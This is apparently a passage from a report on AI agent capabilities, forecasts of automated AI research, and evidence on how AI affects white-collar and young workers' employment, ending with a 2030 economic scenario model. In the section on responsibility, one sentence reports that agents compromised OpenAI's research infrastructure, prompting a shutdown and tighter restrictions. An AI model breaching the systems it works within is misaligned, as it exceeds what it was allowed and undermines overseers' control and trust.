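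Across all these activities, agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In the September data, an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out unclear cases. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so work they think is hopeless may never be counted. The rates probably overstate how much of the whole job agents can do, but the rise since March is still large enough to matter.

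### Arguments that something will stay out of reach

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a face or a weak argument without being able to state the rule they used. David Autor later applied this to automation, arguing that people can't program a computer to do a job if nobody can write down how it works. Language models have weakened this argument because they learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rule. AI-written briefs can win blind comparisons even though no lawyer could fully specify what makes a brief good.

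Tacit knowledge still matters where nobody can check the result quickly. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best when a program can verify the answer. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was the right choice. METR's November tests fit this pattern, since the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

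Much of the knowledge specific to a workplace is in code and logs that an agent can read, which makes it less of an obstacle to automation. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal systems, which no outsider has seen. Agents would have more difficulty with what long-serving colleagues know but have never written down.

The objection that AI can't handle long projects has weakened the most. In 2025 the best models failed half the time on two-hour software tasks, and a year later METR had trouble finding tasks long enough to measure the best models. But none of the benchmarks covered here tests a project that runs for months while the client's goal changes and many team members leave.

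Unreliability is a stronger objection. If an agent succeeds half the time at random, five attempts give at least one success 97 percent of the time, and a quick automatic check can find it. But failures are often not random. METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group. Where there is no quick automatic check, a person has to read everything, and for some tasks reading carefully takes nearly as long as doing the work.

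The argument that AI can't replace professionals because nobody can hold a machine responsible is mostly about law and trust, like the rule that a judge must be a person, and has little to do with ability. Responsibility still matters in practice, because a firm that is liable for what its agents do has to restrict and watch them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams adapted.

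The objection that the 2026 results support best is that a job is a bundle of tasks, and the tasks AI does worst limit the output of the whole job. Suppose agents instantly do the work that takes up 30 hours of a 40-hour week. The worker still has to spend 10 hours on the rest of each week's output, so can produce at most four times as much, and the firm still needs the worker. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August, but the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures, because the least automatable tasks become the bottleneck. The limit rises as models improve, and disappears if they learn to do the remaining 10 hours of work.

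### Cost and actual use

Benchmark scores usually leave out what the work cost. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in August, and $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000. They took freelancers roughly 6,000 hours, an average of about $24 an hour. At that rate, $2,400 would buy about 100 hours of human work.

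So OpenAI's spending makes sense for scarce, highly paid researchers but would often be wasteful for lower-paid work. The comparison is limited because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and most office tasks need far less computing than AI research.

Firms also differ in how much they use the AI already available. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI used it, while adoption at other organisations was lower and more uneven. Fortune (2026) reported in September that even at OpenAI, only a few people seemed comfortable running many agents at once. Firms may therefore not have handed work over even where AI scores highly on benchmarks, and low use outside the AI companies is poor evidence that AI can't do the work.

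### Robots

Physical work is much further from automation than office work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat set movements in spaces that engineers arranged around them. Driverless taxis, a harder achievement, carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but they run on mapped streets and have people on call to help. Humanoid robots could in principle take over jobs designed for human bodies, but they are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, mostly for research, demonstrations and factory trials.

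Progress in robotics is slower partly because there is less data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but no similar record exists of what a hand feels as it finds a vein or loosens a rusted bolt. Robots have to collect much of that experience in real time, where mistakes can break things, or in imperfect simulations. Better AI will help design and control robots, but manufacturers also have to build them in very large numbers. Machines could therefore do most office work for years while people still do most of the lifting, cleaning and repairing.

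### Forecasts

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from people who expect AI to speed up AI research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

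Their main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. They then extended the trend in several ways:

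- A straight-line projection of recent progress gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
- Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines, but largely in response to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects further revisions, including one by Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and lists many sceptics. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher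 by March 2028.

The evidence under these forecasts is thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project has also forecast too much progress and then too little. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Then METR's estimate was so high that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given it less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already warned in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that METR's time horizons were a weak guide to dates, since nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

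The main disagreement is over the step from automating AI research to automating other knowledge work. Optimists argue that if AI can do the research, it can also find ways to train the judgement that models lack now, and the remaining office jobs would follow within months. Sceptics doubt that gains in work that software can check will carry over so easily to other work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures make the automation of AI research in 2027 a serious possibility. The case for all knowledge work is much weaker, because it depends on improvement in the tasks where METR still found the models behind people in November.

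## What has happened to knowledge workers so far

Four years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, most office workers still have jobs, but young people find it harder to get one. The United States has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million, according to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The article summarises a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose researchers estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million, or about 4.5 percent, below its 2005–2019 growth trend. They attribute the gap to slow hiring rather than layoffs, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

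Unemployment figures look less alarming. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. Large-scale automation should also shrink the jobs most at risk, but Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, in an analysis for the Yale Budget Lab that they wrote about for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May that Goldman Sachs economists had found a smaller mismatch between workers and available jobs than in late 2022.

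These measures cover the whole workforce, so they can miss a large change in a small group. Recent graduates have done worse than the average worker. According to SIEPR, their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

### The payroll evidence on young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compare employment growth across the groups for workers of different ages.

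Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in each kind of job at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest. The study's headline figure is 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. The gap has widened by about four points in under a year, from 15 percent in the data to July 2025.

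Older workers in exposed jobs have no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent over the same period. Firms have cut back on hiring young workers, so their number in exposed jobs shrinks as people leave or age out of the group. Young workers are not leaving or losing these jobs more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model from those where they mostly work through tasks with its help. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown more slowly where people delegate more, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of delegation, and the effect shrinks with age. Young workers' employment shows no such slowdown where people mostly work with the model. This difference is the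 hardest part of the study to explain without AI, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would do more harm to jobs where people delegate to Claude than to jobs where they consult it. But tasks that people can delegate to software may also be the easiest to send abroad, which could reduce hiring in the same occupations.

One possible reason why only young workers have suffered is that AI, like them, learned mostly from written material. New graduates mainly offer knowledge from textbooks and courses, while firms value senior staff for what they have learned on the job. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely more on formal, written knowledge. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers with degrees.

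The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison in a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The gap is similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs did far better than the least exposed in the survey but slightly worse in the ADP data. Changes to the survey's population weights may account for part of the difference. The decline therefore looks well supported for the offices most people associate with knowledge work, but 19 percent is a poor estimate for the whole country.

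### What other American data add

Several groups have looked for the same decline in public data. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, 2026) introduces a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it is exposed by the standard of *GPTs are GPTs* and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does without help count twice as much as tasks where it assists. In computing and mathematical jobs, a model could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks, but Claude covers only 33 percent.

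Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent with no exposure, and found no systematic difference since late 2022. Their method could detect a gap of about one percentage point, so it would have clearly shown a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent, similar to the national increase in the 2007–09 recession. It might miss a slower change.

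Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss people who never got a first job. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, and a new graduate may not have one, or may go back to university and not count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how many 22- to 25-year-olds start a new job each month. Hiring into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 percent a month, while the rate for the most exposed occupations was on average 14 percent lower than in 2022. The drop is only just statistically significant, and some of the young people who weren't hired into exposed occupations may have stayed in their old jobs or found different ones.

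Dominski and Lee (2025) find a similar result in the version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that they updated to the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, and by 10 percent among those without a college degree. Total employment in those occupations fell by about 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about what the decline among young workers would produce by itself.

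The size of the effect in public data depends heavily on the method. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the government's monthly household survey up to September 2026. When they added up employment across the country, employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen about 12 percent relative to older workers and other occupations. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight, the gap shrank to 2 percent and could have been due to chance. The survey includes few young people in any one occupation, so small choices like this can change the result a lot. Payroll data cover enough people, but not a representative mix of firms.

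### Whether the firms that use AI hire less

ADP removes firms' identities from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check whether the firms that cut back on young workers are the ones that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, lawyers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

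A Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Daily users and people who reported large productivity gains did no better or worse than the rest. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at workplaces that did not.

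This is the best evidence that something other than AI was holding back young workers up to 2024, but it covers a period when the technology was still weak. Humlum and Vestergaard reported in the 2025 version of the study that chatbots saved users 3 percent of their time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users spent that time on other tasks. A saving that small would not lead a manager to cancel a vacancy. The records also end in December 2024, before agents could reliably do long pieces of work by themselves.

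Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect that reaches both. A firm that uses no AI yet may leave a junior post empty because it expects to buy better AI next year. Goldman Sachs found some sign of this in the United States. Fortune reported in December 2025 that, according to the bank, companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year, though the bank still saw no link between exposure to AI and jobs across the economy.

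American studies of firms that adopted AI have reached conflicting results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms hired juniors more slowly after adopting generative AI, as Meng and Chen note. But SIEPR cites a study of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after a firm adopted AI. The results may differ because the studies defined adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger looked for job advertisements that asked for generative AI skills, while the Ramp researchers looked at what firms spent. Advertising for someone to build AI into the business probably indicates deeper use than having a policy that encourages chatbots, which is what the Danish survey recorded. Spending is an imperfect measure because firms that are already growing tend to buy more of everything, including AI.

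### Interest rates, the pandemic and earlier recessions

In Sweden, the effect of AI on unemployment is difficult to separate from that of a downturn. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026), which uses data analysed by the trade union confederation LO, reports that registered unemployment rose by 45 percent in white-collar occupations and fell by 6 percent in blue-collar ones between November 2022 and July 2026. In earlier downturns, blue-collar workers had suffered most. Within white-collar work, unemployment rose by 47 percent in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and by only 10 percent in the second-lowest quarter. But Farrahi and Enfeldt warn against blaming AI, because its arrival coincided with a downturn and a rise in interest rates. New vacancies also fell by 28 percent in blue-collar occupations, where AI can do very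 little.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to a Brookings review of the research. The AI of that time could do little office work, so it is unlikely to have started the decline. There are other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Managers who work remotely may also prefer experienced staff because juniors are harder to train from a distance.

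Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time at firms with ADP records going back to 2018, and then controlled for other differences between the occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
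| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Opportunities for remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education halves the gap. After adjusting for all three factors, the remaining 8-point gap could be due to chance.

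The smaller estimate, which controls for education, is closer to the truth if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills or if firms needed fewer graduates for other reasons. But AI is best at the kind of work that people go to university to learn, so controlling for education may also remove much of the effect of AI. The data can't separate these explanations because hardly any jobs require a degree and have low exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

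The pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline either. Young people's employment in exposed jobs, many of which they could do from home, rose by 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020, then fell back to its earlier level by November 2022. If firms had only been reversing their pandemic hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points and kept going after interest rates came down.

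Meng and Chen offer a different reason for caution. They applied the same comparison to the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 and the years just after them, and found that employment of young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 15 and 18 percent, compared with 16 percent recently. Software at that time could not do the office work that AI does now, so a decline of this size among young workers can happen without AI. In those recessions, however, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers. This time it did not, and total employment kept growing.

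SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. By then the models had improved and far more firms were using them. Most likely, higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom started the slump in 2022, and AI has contributed a growing part of it since 2024. The size of that part is unknown, and the 8 to 18 points in the table don't set bounds on it, because none of these comparisons isolates AI.

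### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoffs are a poor guide to the effect of AI on jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 American job cuts that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the total over three and a half years is less than they let go in a week.

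Companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are unreliable, because blaming AI makes a company sound modern, while admitting that it hired too many people makes it sound badly run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI an excuse for firms that were overstaffed anyway. According to SIEPR, some companies also cut staff to free money for AI investments. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI, but AI has not taken over their work.

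The count also leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill. Human resources executives told their professional association that AI mostly leads firms to merge roles and avoid hiring. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI reduces American job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, the Miami Herald reported in 2026. That would be 120,000 to 180,000 jobs a year, several times the average pace of announced layoffs, in a country with about 160 million employees. Only 5 percent of firms tell the Census Bureau that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

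People who lose a job to technology tend to be worse off for years. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels of Goldman Sachs used four decades of data on individual Americans to study workers whose occupations shrank because of new technology since 1980. These workers took about a month longer than others to find a new job, and lost more than 3 percent of their real earnings when they did, according to the television station KTVZ. Ten years later they were still 10 percentage points behind. Fortune reported that Mei and Rindels expect recent graduates to cope best with such losses. That may be right for graduates who lose a job, but the main difficulty for young people today is getting a first one, and these data offer little evidence about that.

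### Software developers

Programmers are an obvious group to examine because people use AI for code more than for almost anything else. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study at the Federal Reserve, tracks occupations that need a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7 percent of American jobs. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.8 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1 percent a year afterwards.

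Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the technology industry rather than from AI. To separate the two, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff as it grew or shrank. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of coders fell behind this benchmark by roughly 3 percentage points a year, leaving it around 9 percent below the benchmark after a little more than three years. The method assumes that an industry in difficulty cuts all kinds of staff in proportion, but software firms that had hired too many engineers during the pandemic would probably cut engineers first.

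The number of coders is still growing, and the latest signs are better than those of 2023 and 2024. Job postings for developers on Indeed have grown faster than postings for other jobs over the past year, according to SIEPR. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that the shortfall in postings for the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with the least exposed, narrowed from 40 percent in July to 29 percent in September, though two months are too few to call this a recovery.

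The number of developer jobs could keep growing even as AI writes most of the code. The Technology & Policy Research Initiative at Boston University (TPRI, 2026) argues that automation makes software cheaper and better, so people buy more of it. If each developer produces 50 percent more and customers buy 60 percent more software, firms need about 7 percent more developers. If customers buy only 20 percent more, firms need 20 percent fewer. TPRI says the number of developers has grown alongside past productivity gains. That pattern would end if AI could replace developers outright, because firms would no longer need more people to produce more software.

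AI has had few visible effects on pay so far. After ChatGPT's release, base salaries grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average even if nobody's salary increased. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of many developers' pay. The work itself has changed more. In one experiment, programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished tasks 56 percent faster, and the less experienced gained most. Studies inside companies found gains of 10 to 30 percent.

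### Customer-service agents

Employment has weakened more in call centres than in almost any other kind of office. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2026 that call centre employment was 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent in Canada and 27 percent in Germany, according to Webull's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*. These estimates depend on the trend the bank chose, and companies moving their call centres abroad would also lower employment in rich countries.

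In a well-known experiment, a company gave its support agents an AI assistant, and they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and weaker agents improved by 30 percent. The best agents did not get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. So the assistant passed on to beginners some of what experienced agents already knew.

Those results are compatible with the payroll data, which show firms hiring fewer beginners in customer service, if the number of customers with problems stays about the same. A call centre where everyone handles 15 percent more calls needs 13 percent fewer people for the same number of calls, and it can cut staff by not replacing those who leave. Cheaper software increases demand for software, but few customers will call a helpline more often because its staff are quicker. Newer systems also answer customers without any agent, which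 the experiment did not test. Massenkoff and McCrory rank customer-service representative as the second most exposed occupation, because companies increasingly connect Claude to their own systems to do the job's main tasks.

Wages have adjusted much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. Employers rarely cut wages outright, so pay may take longer to change. The small change in pay may also reflect two opposite effects. An assistant that makes beginners nearly as good as experts lowers the value of experience, while software that takes over the simple calls leaves workers with those that require more skill.

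### Office clerks

The young workers who have lost the most ground include people without degrees. Dominski and Lee find that the decline among people under 30 is in clerical and customer-facing jobs, which mostly involve routine information handling. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations has not risen, which suggests that fewer are entering them, not that more are losing their jobs. Exposed occupations also offer fewer part-time jobs, and their full-time workers have become older and better educated.

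Experience may also protect clerks less than it protects professionals. In occupations where few workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to 30. A lawyer with eight years in practice knows clients, judges and opponents, and much of that knowledge isn't written down, whereas eight years' experience makes a data-entry clerk faster, and software can supply that speed. By Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, Claude already covers about two thirds of the tasks of data-entry staff.

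The Danish evidence is more encouraging. People who used chatbots were more likely than others to change occupation, most often moving into office support and IT support, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. The movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest chatbots gave them expertise they would otherwise have lacked. People who change occupation usually do so for better pay, so some of that gain would have come without AI, and too few people moved to raise average earnings.

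AI is also creating new tasks, such as checking what it has written and deciding how colleagues may use it. At Danish workplaces that did not promote AI, about 8 percent of chatbot users reported such tasks, compared with 17 percent at workplaces that did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the creation of new tasks keeps labour's share of income steady, but much of this new work exists only because AI still makes mistakes that a person has to catch.

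## Scenarios for 2030

Employment data up to 2026 are consistent with AI having only a small effect on the economy, but also with the small effects so far being the start of a large one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models output, wages and unemployment in 2030 from assumptions about AI. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

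The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, which earns more if people believe that AI will soon do a lot of work. The equations and parameters are public, so readers can check the arithmetic without trusting the company. The choice of scenarios is harder to check. Readers tend to assume that the middle of the three is the most likely, though the paper gives no reason to do so. Economists including Acemoglu and Autor commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

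### One contract review

In the model, the economy consists of a vast number of tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Knowledge workers make up 62 percent of employees, and AI affects only their tasks. Firms assign each task to a person or to capital, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper, buyers want only about 5 percent more of it.

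Suppose that a review costs $100 in wages, and that AI brings the saving assumed in the middle scenario:

1. An AI review costs $64. The firm stops paying a person $100 and pays $64 to the owners of the software and computers.
2. At the lower price, buyers order about 25 percent more reviews. They now spend about $80 on reviews and have $20 left for other things, many of which still need human work.
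3. Firms need more computers and other capital. The capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price, so capital becomes more expensive and its owners keep part of the gain.
4. Workers get the rest. AI does 12 percent of all work in this scenario, and the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher in 2030 if the rental price stayed the same. Because that price rises by 4.6 percent, the wage ends up only about 2 percent higher.
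5. Firms want fewer contract reviewers and more electricians and cooks, whose work a richer economy needs and AI doesn't touch. For every four pieces of knowledge work that machines take over, one new one appears for people.
6. Firms would keep all their reviewers if pay fell far enough at once. In the model, pay closes only half of that gap in a year, so firms lay some of them off. An hour spent looking for work outside the reviewer's own group of occupations counts for only 8 percent as much as an hour spent looking inside it, so many of them stay unemployed for a long time.

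### The three scenarios

The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms give it, and what happens to the people who did it before.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
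| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
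| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81 percent. Knowledge workers' total pay falls by 31 percent, and other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount. The gains would be large enough to compensate the losers, which Korinek and colleagues estimate would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year.

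The 60 percent starting point is a conventional figure, well above the current record low, so the 15-point fall is more informative than the 45 percent level. Some forecasters take even faster scenarios seriously. In this one, AI does about half of all knowledge work by 2030, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well be able to do all of it before 2028.

The parameter for how easily the economy can add capital is the same in all three scenarios, and it matters a great deal to workers. Korinek and colleagues chose a higher value than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, because firms can build data centres in a year or two and finance them from anywhere in the world. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above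 it.

The results also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if knowledge workers' pay could fall freely, it would end 42 percent below its no-AI path and their unemployment rate would be 2.6 percent. If pay hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24 percent. The model is much more informative about knowledge workers' total loss than about how that loss would be split between lower pay and lost jobs.

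Less capable AI could be worse for workers as a group. In one variant, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario but replaces people as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would have earned. Firms switch to machines that are only a little cheaper than people, so the replaced workers lose their whole wage while the economy gains little.

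### What Americans expect

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether AI would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues then used each person's answers as inputs to the model.

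The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. The answers imply a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagree widely. For example, 39 percent expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it will never happen.

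The match is close partly because the survey didn't cover four of the parameters, such as the number of new tasks, and Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for them. The result also depends on the list of tasks. Based on that list, the median knowledge worker expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When Morning Consult asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure would put AI's abilities below those in the modest scenario.

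Anthropic's staff expect far more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of them expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the staff's answers imply median GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, against 5.4 percent for the public. Staff see the newest models first, but they also do the kind of work that AI does best, so their experience may be a poor guide to other offices.

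### What the model leaves out

The model has no robots. Electricians and cooks gain from AI in every scenario partly because no machine competes for their jobs. Capable robots would raise output further, but they would also lower the labour share, reduce or reverse the 34 percent wage gain and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely for this reason.

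The model also leaves out falling demand, because its GDP depends on what the economy can produce and not on whether people can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, and the firms that sell to them then cut staff too, so this omission makes GDP too high and unemployment too low, most of all in the extreme scenario. The model also leaves out spending on data centres, which raises GDP and lowers unemployment while the building lasts.

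Politics would probably slow automation. Voters who oppose data centres or want a pause in AI development could reduce both the GDP gain and the job losses. Income support and retraining would reduce the harm to workers. A tax on automation would save some jobs but reduce output, while subsidies for AI would speed up both the GDP gain and the job losses.

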